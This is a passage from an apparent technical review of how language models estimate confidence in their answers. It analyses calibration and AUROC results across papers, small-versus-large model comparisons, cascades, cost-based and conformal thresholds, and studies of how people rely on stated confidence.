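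This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the type of task along with the tool. The search questions were factual, and the code questions were mathematical. The model was also small. Barkan and colleagues' agents could run code too, and the Sonnet models still became more overconfident as they worked. Even in Xuan and colleagues' results, the model was far too confident after training with the code interpreter. It solved only 18% of the AIME 2024 problems, with an ECE of 0.69.

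Rewarding accurate confidence helps agents, but the original RLCR reward nearly halved Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on NQ, from 43.1% to 22.3%. The model's ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.09 and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.94, so it would look like by far the best agent on those measures alone. These figures fit an agent that states only 0% or 100% confidence. It would have claimed certainty on about 31% of the questions, been right on 71% of those, and given up on the rest.

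A likely cause is RLCR's weak incentive to keep trying on hard questions. Xuan and colleagues' own reward always gives a correct answer at least one point:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

With $\beta_1=\beta_2=\beta$, the average reward for an honest agent with success probability $p$ is $p+\beta p^2$, compared with $p^2$ under RLCR. If $\beta$ is 1, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.13 to the reward instead of 0.03. With equal weights, this is a rescaled version of RLCR in which the confidence penalty counts for less. With unequal weights, the confidence that earns the most reward is no longer the true probability. The agent kept trying to answer, and its accuracy on NQ stayed at 45.5%. Its ECE fell to 0.30, which is still poor calibration.

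### Finding an error and fixing it

A system that withholds doubtful answers only needs to detect errors. Fixing them is harder because the model also has to find a better answer. When Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma judge its trivia answers and then answer again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. Only about a third of these new answers were right, whether Gemma had rejected or approved the original.

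The model's stated confidence was almost useless for predicting which corrections would work, with an AUROC of 0.524. The probe at the line break did slightly better, at 0.614. It reached 0.774 with Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.862 with Gemma on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The signal remained useful after the team accounted for how likely the model was to know the answer in the first place, which is their best evidence that the activations contain more than a measure of question difficulty. But the patterns that predicted successful corrections differed between the two tasks, so a probe trained on one probably wouldn't work on the other.

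Gulati and Wunder found a similar gap in mathematics. They handled doubtful answers by generating five new solutions and taking the most common result. When they did this for every GSM8K problem, Llama's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 89.5%. The new solutions corrected 120 answers but made 28 right answers wrong. For Gemma 3 12B, they corrected 19 and made 7 wrong.

Using the probe to choose which tenth of the problems to solve again improved Llama's accuracy by 2.2 points more than choosing at random, about a quarter of the advantage that perfect selection would have given. Answers with low confidence scores are likely to be wrong, but the model would get many of them wrong again. The best problems to retry are those where the first answer is wrong but the model usually does better, and a score trained only on correctness doesn't distinguish these from problems the model would keep getting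 wrong.

Reasoning errors may be harder to find than to fix. Chen, Su and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues, in which models could correct an error once they knew where it was but had trouble locating it. In Chen, Su and colleagues' own experiments, models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false step. Changing the label on that step had a large effect on whether models pointed it out, but it changed the share of correct final answers by at most 17 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. With 30 tasks, these experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results mean that counting the errors a model reports is a poor way to estimate how many it corrects. An operator who wants to use a confidence score to trigger a second attempt should count how many wrong answers that attempt corrects and how many right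 answers it makes wrong.

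## Whether a small model can outperform a larger one

A small model could outperform a larger one by answering more questions correctly, by giving better confidence scores, or by producing more correct answers for the same money. Chen and Yoon's claim that small models can "decisively outperform larger counterparts" is about selective prediction, where the result depends on both the answers and the confidence scores. A small model can therefore win because of task training unrelated to self-evaluation, or because researchers paired the larger model with a poor scoring method, and both happened in the tests of ASPIRE.

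### ASPIRE against OPT-30B

Chen and colleagues compared their small models with OPT-30B, which has eleven times as many parameters as OPT-2.7B but received no task training. These are the accuracies:

| Model | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, no task training | 60.7% | 21.4% | 36.0% |
| OPT-30B, no task training | 71.1% | 39.4% | 41.4% |
| OPT-350M, after task training | 59.5% | 8.3% | 64.7% |
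| OPT-1.3B, after task training | 76.9% | 21.7% | 80.9% |
| OPT-2.7B, after task training | 80.5% | 29.2% | 83.3% |

Task training, the first stage of ASPIRE, made OPT-2.7B more accurate than OPT-30B on CoQA and SQuAD, where a passage contains the answer. On TriviaQA, where the model has to answer from memory, OPT-30B stayed 10 points ahead. All of the small model's gain in accuracy comes from this first stage, before it learns to judge its own answers.

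On SQuAD, OPT-350M beat OPT-30B by 23 points with about one eighty-sixth of the parameters. The SQuAD prompt contained no worked examples to show OPT-30B how short the answers should be, and the word-overlap rule penalises extra words, so the smaller model's higher score probably doesn't mean it understood the passages better. On TriviaQA, where the prompt contained five examples, the larger model scored higher.

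The comparison of confidence scores is less fair still. The two AUROCs in Google's blog post, 51.3% and 80.3%, come from different models with different scoring methods, and the paper's results make it possible to go from one to the other in steps:

| Model and score | AUROC on CoQA |
|---|---|
| OPT-30B, P(True) | 51.3% |
| OPT-2.7B, P(True) | 51.8% |
| OPT-2.7B, semantic entropy | 71.0% |
| OPT-2.7B after task training, semantic entropy | 74.6% |
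| OPT-2.7B after task training, ASPIRE | 80.3% |

About two thirds of the increase comes from replacing P(True) with semantic entropy, which needs no training. Chen and colleagues tested OPT-30B only with P(True) and the similar correct/wrong question, although Kuhn and colleagues had already run semantic entropy on the same model. Chen and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation is not effective for high-capacity models, but the two methods they tested worked just as badly on the small model, so their failure is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

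ASPIRE also had a much higher AUACC than OPT-30B, at 0.926 against 0.720 on CoQA, 0.551 against 0.369 on TriviaQA and 0.947 against 0.462 on SQuAD. The formula for perfect ranking, $a(1-\ln a)$, gives the highest AUACC that OPT-30B could have reached at its accuracy with a better confidence score. On SQuAD this limit is 0.779, so no score could have closed the gap. On CoQA it is 0.953, but semantic entropy on the untrained OPT-2.7B covered only about half the distance from random to perfect ranking, and the same performance would give OPT-30B about 0.83. The small model therefore does outperform the larger one on these two datasets, mainly because its answers are better.

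On TriviaQA, however, ranking OPT-30B's answers at random would have given an AUACC of 0.394, better than the reported 0.369. A score for OPT-30B would have to cover 43% of the distance from random to perfect ranking to beat ASPIRE. Plain perplexity covered 48% on the untrained OPT-1.3B and 59% on the untrained OPT-2.7B, so it would probably have been enough. The small model's advantage on TriviaQA therefore probably depends on the choice of score for OPT-30B, although Chen and Yoon present it as the case where a less accurate small model does better at selective prediction.

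A fair comparison would train both models on the same questions, try the same scoring methods on both, mark all answers by the same rule, and compare the two systems at equal coverage or equal cost. Chen and colleagues did train three sizes of OPT and three of GPT-2 in the same way. Within each family, the larger model always had higher accuracy and AUACC. It also had higher AUROC, except that GPT2-XL scored 0.784 on SQuAD and the smaller GPT2-Large scored 0.792.

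### Newer small models against untrained large ones

Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern with models from 2025. The table compares Qwen3-4B after supervised training with Qwen3-30B as released. Each cell gives the small model's result first.

| Task | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 89.3% / 89.1% | 0.839 / 0.778 | 0.013 / 0.100 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.5% / 85.1% | 0.847 / 0.847 | 0.014 / 0.124 |
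| AG News | 90.4% / 83.5% | 0.842 / 0.710 | 0.022 / 0.155 |
| HellaSwag | 91.3% / 87.4% | 0.898 / 0.857 | 0.040 / 0.102 |
| GSM8K | 94.6% / 96.4% | 0.897 / 0.787 | 0.030 / 0.026 |
| TriviaQA, no text | 52.5% / 73.0% | 0.908 / 0.859 | 0.050 / 0.181 |
| TriviaQA, with texts | 72.3% / 83.1% | 0.924 / 0.835 | 0.066 / 0.124 |
| Average | 82.0% / 85.4% | 0.879 / 0.810 | 0.034 / 0.116 |

The small model's scores rank answers at least as well as the larger model's on every task, and they are better calibrated on all but GSM8K. But the larger model is more accurate on average, and by a wide margin when the answer has to come from memory.

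This gap in accuracy limits how much a good confidence score can help. A model that gets 52.5% of all questions right can be right on at most $0.525/c$ of the questions it answers at coverage $c$. At 72% coverage this limit is 73%, which is Qwen3-30B's accuracy when it answers every question. So if a system has to answer more than 72% of TriviaQA questions, no confidence score can make the 4B model as accurate as the larger one. At low coverage, the small model could still be more accurate.

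Before the extra training, Qwen3-4B had an average AUROC of 0.806, slightly below Qwen3-30B's 0.810, so its later lead comes entirely from the training. If the same training raised Qwen3-30B's score by as much, the larger model would reach 0.883 and be slightly ahead again, but Xie and colleagues trained only the smaller one. The two models may also differ less in running costs than in size, because Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

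Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, report that a 4-billion-parameter model can judge its own answers better than frontier models, the most capable ones available, judge theirs. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. At first they put Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule in the prompt and varied the confidence threshold. This failed because the model's behavior changed little with the threshold, and it refused too many questions even when errors carried no penalty.

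Two other approaches worked better. In one, the model stated its confidence and received the same reward as in RLCR. In the other, the confidence score was the critic's prediction at the end of an answer. The critic is a second network that some reinforcement learning algorithms train to predict the reward.

The team tested these models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA's factual questions. They asked the frontier models to state their confidence but didn't train them. In the table, "net score" is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions when the system withholds every answer with a confidence below 50%, so a system that never answers gets 0. The score is calculated from the team's reported figures for accuracy and for how often each system was right to answer or abstain.

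| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | AUROC | Net score | SimpleQA: accuracy | AUROC | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 39.8 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.699 | 9.7 | 54.5% | 0.556 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | −37.1 | 6.2% | 0.561 | −79.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 17.7 | 5.8% | 0.704 | −40.2 |
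| Qwen3-4B, critic's score | 38.7% | 0.881 | 18.4 | 3.1% | 0.734 | −73.3 |

On BeyondAIME, the trained 4B model was much better than GPT-5 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC 20 percentage points higher. If each problem counts once, GPT-5's AUROC has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance. Training also made the small model useful on these problems, raising its net score from well below zero to well above it, and higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But GPT-5's net score was still more than twice the small model's, because GPT-5 solved far more problems.

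The paper's main measure does not show this difference. It averages over all possible thresholds and takes the logarithm of how much abstaining improves the ratio of right to wrong answers. One version of the 4B model scored 0.806, which means that abstaining multiplied its ratio by 2.2, from 0.63 right answers for every wrong one to about 1.4. GPT-5 scored 0.207, which means that its ratio was multiplied by only 1.2, but it rose from 2.1 to about 2.6.

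The AUROCs are also hard to compare because each model ranks its own answers, and some sets of answers are easier to rank than others. A weak model may fail on many problems that are obviously too hard for it, while a strong model's remaining mistakes may look much like its correct solutions. This could explain why the 4B model had a slightly higher AUROC than GPT-5 before any training. Wu, Liu and colleagues call AUROC a fair way to compare weak and strong models because it doesn't depend on accuracy. The formula doesn't, but it also doesn't correct for how hard each model's answers are to rank. Having both models grade the same answers would be a better test.

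The paper describes the 4B model's calibration error on SimpleQA as on par with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. The small model's error is 0.459, compared with 0.451 for Gemini and 0.307 for Grok-4, so it is about as badly calibrated as Gemini and clearly worse than Grok-4. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it would give between 40 and 46 wrong answers per 100 questions and at most 6 right ones. Training on mathematics improved the ranking of its factual answers, but users would still do better to ignore all of its answers to such questions. GPT-5 beat the small model on every measure here. The frontier models in this comparison date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

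### When both sizes get the same training

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Their method has the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the target is the share of several attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates whether that particular answer is right. These are the results for the second estimate, with the 7B model first:

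| Test | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math (training task) | 78.0% / 81.7% | 0.806 / 0.797 | 0.028 / 0.022 |
| GPQA | 38.2% / 58.0% | 0.585 / 0.731 | 0.093 / 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% / 57.0% | 0.809 / 0.857 | 0.082 / 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% / 4.9% | 0.669 / 0.673 | 0.296 / 0.399 |

Before this training, the 30B model's AUROC on Big-Math was only 0.609. A study that trained only the smaller model would have reported that it outperformed the 30B model by 20 percentage points, but the difference is one point when both are trained.

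The larger model was better at detecting errors on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. It also led by 2 to 11 points when trained with three other methods that elicit confidence after the answer. GPQA has only 198 questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but scores may transfer better to difficult subjects when the model knows more about them.

The comparison doesn't isolate size, though. The two models have different architectures, and the 30B model was less accurate on TriviaQA than the 7B one. The first part of the training, which covers only the estimate made before reasoning, also took 400 of the 500 steps for the smaller model and 100 for the larger.

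On a narrow task, model size may matter very little for calibration. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) fine-tuned models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to predict users' next "like" in Luxembourgish data. The 3B model had an ECE of 0.0087, and the 8B model had an ECE of 0.0056. The 8B model was also more accurate, but a developer who mainly needs well-calibrated probabilities would lose almost nothing by choosing the 3B model.

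### When neither model gets extra training

Without extra training, a larger model usually knows more, but its confidence scores aren't reliably better. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested nine scoring methods on five models. The most accurate model on a dataset never had the best AUROC on that dataset. The table shows results for two of the methods on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. The likelihood in the table is length-normalised.

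| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.2% | 0.639 | 0.670 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 40.1% | 0.500 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.9% | 0.675 | 0.693 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19.1% | 0.669 | 0.696 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 20.2% | 0.652 | 0.696 |

P(True) makes gpt-oss-120B look useless at judging its answers, but it's the best of the five when measured by likelihood. Using only P(True) for the comparison would have repeated the mistake made three years earlier with OPT-30B, a much weaker model.

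Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that the reliability of confidence scores stays largely stable across model sizes. This conclusion is provisional because they compared each model's best method, chosen using the test questions, and even those AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA. One of the tested models, gpt-oss-120B, also graded all the answers. Still, there is no sign in the results that larger models are generally better at detecting their own errors.

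A small model may detect its own errors fairly well and still give few correct answers. Ministral 3 3B reached an AUROC of 0.736 on MedMCQA with its best method, but only about a fifth of its answers were right. Even if its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, and it answered only the half of the questions with the highest scores, its accuracy on them would be about 38%. GPT-4.1 is more accurate than that when it answers every question.

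The evidence on confidence stated as a percentage is more mixed. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), accuracy rose and expected calibration error (ECE) fell with size in every model family. But the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model and task, so the larger models were better calibrated only because more of their answers were right. On harder questions, these models would be overconfident again.

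*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same family, the larger model was better calibrated 8 times and worse 7 times, and on average it was slightly worse. Which size is better calibrated can also depend on the measure. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025), smaller models did better on ECE but worse on Brier score when judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the study's other task, the 70-billion-parameter model did best on both measures.

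### Using a small model and a large one together

A small model can save money without outperforming a large one. In a cascade, the small model answers first, and the system sends the questions it is least confident about to the large model. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and an answer costs 1 unit from the small model and 10 from the large one. The system accepts the small model's answers to 600 questions, and 90% of them are right. The large model answers the other 400 and gets 70% right, compared with the 40% the small model would have gotten. The cascade gets 820 questions right and costs 5,000 units, half the cost of sending every question to the large model.

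| System | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 700 | 1,000 |
| Cascade that passes on 400 questions at random | 760 | 5,000 |
| Cascade that passes on the 400 least confident | 820 | 5,000 |
| Large model alone | 850 | 10,000 |

The confidence score should be compared with the random cascade, because sending any 400 questions to a better model helps. In this invented example, using the score adds 60 right answers over the random cascade without sending more questions to the better model.

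The large model alone is still the most accurate. It gets 850 questions right in total and 280 of the 400 difficult ones, so it must get 570 of the other 600 right, compared with the small model's 540. In general, if the cascade passes on a share $d$ of the questions, its accuracy is

$$A_{\text{cascade}} = A_{\text{large}} - (1-d)\left(A_{\text{large}}^{\text{kept}} - A_{\text{small}}^{\text{kept}}\right)$$

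where "kept" means accuracy on the questions that the small model keeps. A cascade can therefore beat the large model only if the small one is more accurate on those questions, which might happen after task training. Otherwise the operator is trading accuracy for money. Here the cascade saves 5,000 units and makes 30 more errors, so it's the better choice if an error costs less than about 167 units, or roughly 17 answers from the large model.

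A confidence score trained on correctness isn't ideal for deciding which questions to send to the large model. The large model gets 120 of the 400 difficult questions wrong, so the system uses 1,200 units on them without getting a correct answer. The best score for a cascade would predict where the large model will do better than the small one, which requires training data from both models.

An operator could also decide which model to use before the small model answers. In the example, this would save at most 400 units, or 8% of the cascade's total, and the decision would probably be worse. When Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence only before reasoning, AUROC on Big-Math was 0.681 for the 7B model and 0.508 for the 30B. Methods that elicited confidence after reasoning scored between 0.75 and 0.81.

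Xie and colleagues suggest passing doubtful questions to a larger model, but they didn't measure how well this works. They did test a system with the same structure, in which Qwen3-4B looks up documents instead of calling a larger model. The model first answers a TriviaQA question from memory. If its confidence is below a threshold, it retrieves documents, answers again, and returns the answer with the higher confidence.

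| Model | Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Gain in accuracy | Expected gain if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.1 points | 4.4 points |
| | 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.6 points | 5.4 points |
| | always retrieve | 100% | 17.8 points | 17.8 points |
| After supervised training | 0.2 | 19.4% | 8.3 points | 3.8 points |
| | 0.7 | 57.6% | 18.8 points | 11.4 points |
| | always retrieve | 100% | 19.8 points | 19.8 points |

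The last column is the gain from always retrieving, multiplied by the share of questions with retrieval. Both models' scores beat random choice by a wide margin. With a threshold of 0.7, the trained model got 95% of the possible gain from 58% of the retrievals.

Supervised training mainly gave the operator more control over how often the model retrieved. At the lowest threshold tested, 0.01, the original model retrieved for 21.5% of questions and got 44% of its possible gain. The trained model got 42% of its own possible gain by retrieving for 19.4%, which is only slightly more efficient. But the original model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed how often it retrieved. With such a score, the operator of a cascade wouldn't be able to choose how often to use the larger model.

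With the threshold at 0.7, the trained 4B model's accuracy on TriviaQA was about 71%, close to the 73% that Qwen3-30B reached from memory. Qwen3-30B reached 83% when it also had documents.

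## Using the score in decisions, and whether people decide better

The right confidence threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how much effort or money it takes to prevent one. A threshold of 0.7 worked well for deciding when Qwen3-4B should look up documents, but it would be dangerously low for deciding which drug doses to leave unchecked.

### Working out a threshold from costs

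Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 units and a check by a person costs 5. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, accepting it unchecked costs $100(1-p)$ on average, which is less than 5 only if $p$ is above 0.95. In general, the system should accept an answer when

$$p > 1-\frac{C_{\text{check}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

This rule needs calibrated confidence. Suppose a model gives 97% confidence to each answer in a group, but only 85% of them are right. The system accepts them all because the expected loss is 3 units per answer, but the actual loss averages 15. Checking them would have limited the loss to 5 units each. This can happen even when the model's AUROC is good.

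The rule also assumes that the check always catches the error. If the reviewer catches only a share $r$ of errors, each check prevents less damage on average, and the threshold becomes $1-C_{\text{check}}/(r\,C_{\text{error}})$. With a reviewer who catches half of the errors, the threshold falls from 95% to 90%, so fewer answers are worth checking.

The threshold can vary by question. With the same 5-unit check, it is 50% if an error costs 10 units and 99.5% if an error costs 1,000. A company could reasonably let the same system answer questions about opening hours freely and send nearly every question about medication to a pharmacist.

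An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers can check only a set number of the most doubtful answers, however doubtful the rest are. Gulati and Wunder point out that this policy depends only on the order of the scores, so calibration isn't required. The drawback is that when the model makes more errors, the reviewers still check the same number of answers and more errors get through.

### Setting the threshold on held-out data

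An operator can choose a threshold by labeling some answers from the actual task, keeping them out of all training, and adding up the losses each threshold would have produced on them. This doesn't require taking the model's percentages at face value, and it works with a score on any scale, including scores like ASPIRE's that are hard to read as probabilities.

The ten invented answers used earlier to compare measures show the method and its main danger, which is choosing a threshold from too few answers. The two most confident answers were right, and the third was wrong. Checking all ten would cost 50 units. Accepting the top two and checking the rest would cost 40, but accepting the third as well would raise the total to 135. The best threshold is just below the second answer's confidence, but only two correct answers support it. Even if only half of such answers were right, both would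 be right a quarter of the time.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to turn such a test into a guarantee. The operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate among accepted answers and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. Suppose a threshold accepts $n$ of the held-out answers and $k$ of those are wrong. The upper bound $b$ on the true error rate is the solution of

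$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

In words, $b$ is the error rate at which seeing so few errors would have had only a probability of $\delta$. To promise an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, an operator who has fixed the threshold in advance can tolerate this many errors:

| Accepted held-out answers | Errors allowed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
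| 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

With fewer than 59 accepted answers, even a perfect record isn't enough.

Trying many thresholds on the same answers makes it likely that one will look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm allows for this by searching in a limited number of steps and dividing the permitted failure probability, $\delta$, among them. With 1,000 labelled answers there are about ten steps, so each gets 0.5% instead of 5%. A threshold that accepts 200 answers is then allowed only two errors instead of four. On ImageNet, a large image-classification test, the algorithm guaranteed a top-five error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability, while the classifier labelled almost 60% of the images.

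The guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the system then withholds more answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that most AUROCs for realistic factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding over half of the correct answers, so a system that used to answer 100 questions would answer fewer than 40.

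Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques for setting thresholds, offer a related guarantee. One version, from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), needs only a count of the wrong answers that the system would have accepted. With $n$ labelled answers, the operator picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $k$ is that count. The chance that the next question gets a wrong answer that the system accepts is then at most $\alpha$, averaged over the possible sets of labelled answers. With 999 labelled answers and $\alpha$ at 2%, up to 19 accepted errors are allowed.

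This 2% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If the system answers only 40% of them, errors could make up 5% of the answers that users see, so an operator who advertised "at most 2% errors" would mislead users.

### When the questions change

Both guarantees assume that future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose 2% of accepted answers to easy questions are wrong, compared with 12% for hard questions. If easy questions make up 90% of the accepted answers, the overall error rate is 3%. If their share falls to half, the error rate rises to 7%, even though the model, score and threshold haven't changed.

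The example also shows that a guarantee about the average doesn't protect every user. Someone who asked only hard questions faced a 12% error rate from the start. An operator who knows which groups matter can test each one separately, but each group then needs enough labelled answers of its own.

Scores can also fail on new tasks for other reasons, as the tests on unfamiliar questions showed. Gulati and Wunder therefore advise operators to validate the score again after any change to the model, the data or how the system generates answers. They say their results are specific to the setup they tested, and they don't consider people who deliberately manipulate the questions or scores. A formal guarantee would also fail under such manipulation, because an attacker can look for wrong answers that get high scores.

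Reviewers should also check a random sample of accepted answers. If they see only the doubtful ones, they can't tell when the model has started making confident mistakes.

### Looking up documents only when in doubt

Xie and colleagues' retrieval experiment is a useful test of thresholds in an automated system because its trade-off is easy to understand. With the threshold at 0.7, the trained model skipped about 42 of every 100 retrievals on TriviaQA, which together would have added only one right answer.

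A retrieval differs from a reliable check because the documents don't always contain the answer. The system gave the model up to five documents of 2,000 tokens each, and about 28% of the model's answers were wrong even when the system retrieved documents for every question. A retrieval is worthwhile if the increase in the chance of being right, multiplied by the penalty for an error, exceeds the penalty for the retrieval.

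The table applies this rule to the published results, with a retrieval costing 1 unit. Each cell gives the tested threshold with the lowest total cost, and that cost per 100 questions.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Original Qwen3-4B | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 (cost 135) | 0.2 (cost 137) |
| 10 | always retrieve (cost 380) | 0.7 (cost 345) |
| 100 | always retrieve (cost 2,902) | 0.9 (cost 2,866) |

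The better confidence score saves the most in the middle row, about 9%. At the thresholds tested, the original model retrieved for either at most 31% of questions or all of them, while the trained model's retrieval rate ranged from 1.6% to 83.5%.

If errors are cheap, the original model costs slightly less, because supervised training made the trained model a little worse at answering from memory. If errors are very expensive, both models should retrieve nearly every time, so the score rarely changes the decision. These totals are based on the thresholds that work best on the test questions themselves, so they slightly understate the cost. They still show why a large improvement in calibration can save little money.

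### Trust is different from a good decision

Software applies a threshold the same way every time, but a person who reads "80% sure" may ignore the number or take it as a reason to stop checking.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. More of either can be good or bad, depending on whether the advice is right. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered people's trust in the models but did not significantly change how confident they were in deciding when to rely on a model. Lower trust alone is therefore poor evidence that people have learned which answers to doubt.

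A better test measures separately how people respond to right and wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did this with 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when only the model was right, and resisted it 65% of the time when only they were right.

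With a supporting citation, physicians' adoption of right advice rose from 34% to 77%, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. The citations made the advice more persuasive without helping physicians tell right advice from wrong. A useful confidence score should raise one of these rates without such a fall in the other.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could judge a model's reliability from its explanations. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They didn't see the model's own confidence.

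With ordinary explanations, participants' estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities on the same questions. The explanations therefore didn't convey most of the models' information about which answers to doubt. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence closely followed the wording. The researchers then simulated a system that matches its wording to the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the responses where the wording already matched. With these responses, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result is promising but indirect, because no participant used such a system.

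Participants' own answers didn't become more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to choose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The questions covered specialised subjects, so people who correctly doubted an answer usually didn't know a better one.

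Participants in the experiment couldn't consult an expert or leave a question unanswered, which are the main things someone would do with a doubtful answer in practice. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit where those options are available, but it does show that recognising doubtful answers isn't enough to improve decisions.

### When a confidence score makes people overconfident

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to a model's stated confidence. The study analysed data from 1,161 participants, who answered ten yes/no reasoning questions and estimated their chance of being right. They then saw nothing new, a model's answer, or the answer with the model's stated confidence, and could revise their own answers and estimates. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates.

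| What participants saw | Accuracy, before → after | Own confidence, before → after | Overconfidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 4.0 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 8.7 points |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 14.6 points |

The model's answer made people more accurate. Adding its confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy further, but it made them significantly more overconfident.

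That can lead to worse decisions even when the answers are the same. Suppose a person loses 5 units by checking an answer and 25 by accepting a wrong one, so they should check whenever they are less than 80% sure. Someone with the average confidence of the answer-only group would check and lose 5 units, while someone with the average confidence of the group that also saw the model's confidence would skip the check and lose 7.5 on average.

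However, the confidence that Sun and colleagues showed people was badly calibrated. The average stated confidence of GPT-4o, o1 and a small Llama 3.1 ranged from 85% to 96%, while their accuracy ranged from 62% to 81%. The models were right nearly 80% of the time when their confidence was above 90%, but only about half the time when it was 90% or lower, which is no better than chance on a yes/no question.

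The stated confidence therefore contained useful information, but to use it, people would have had to know that "85%" meant roughly 50%. A recalibrated score could have shown them the lower number. No group in the study saw recalibrated scores, so the harm it found applies to the raw percentages, and it does not show whether trained confidence would help.

### Medical questions and the temptation to stop checking

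*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied what happens when people can check an answer for themselves. The 192 participants had degrees but no medical jobs. Each answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, and could follow links or search the web. Half of the model's answers were wrong.

One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole response, a score for each step of the argument, or highlights on words the model had given a low probability.

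| Uncertainty shown | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole response | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed final accuracy. With 384 decisions per group, chance alone could produce differences of about 7 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. But all three groups that saw uncertainty did slightly worse than the group that saw none, so the results don't suggest a large benefit.

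Highlighted words made people more likely to agree with the model, by similar amounts whether it was right or wrong. Half of the model's answers were wrong by design, so the two effects on people's accuracy cancelled out. With a more accurate model, the extra agreement would probably have raised people's accuracy, although they would still have been worse at rejecting the model's mistakes.

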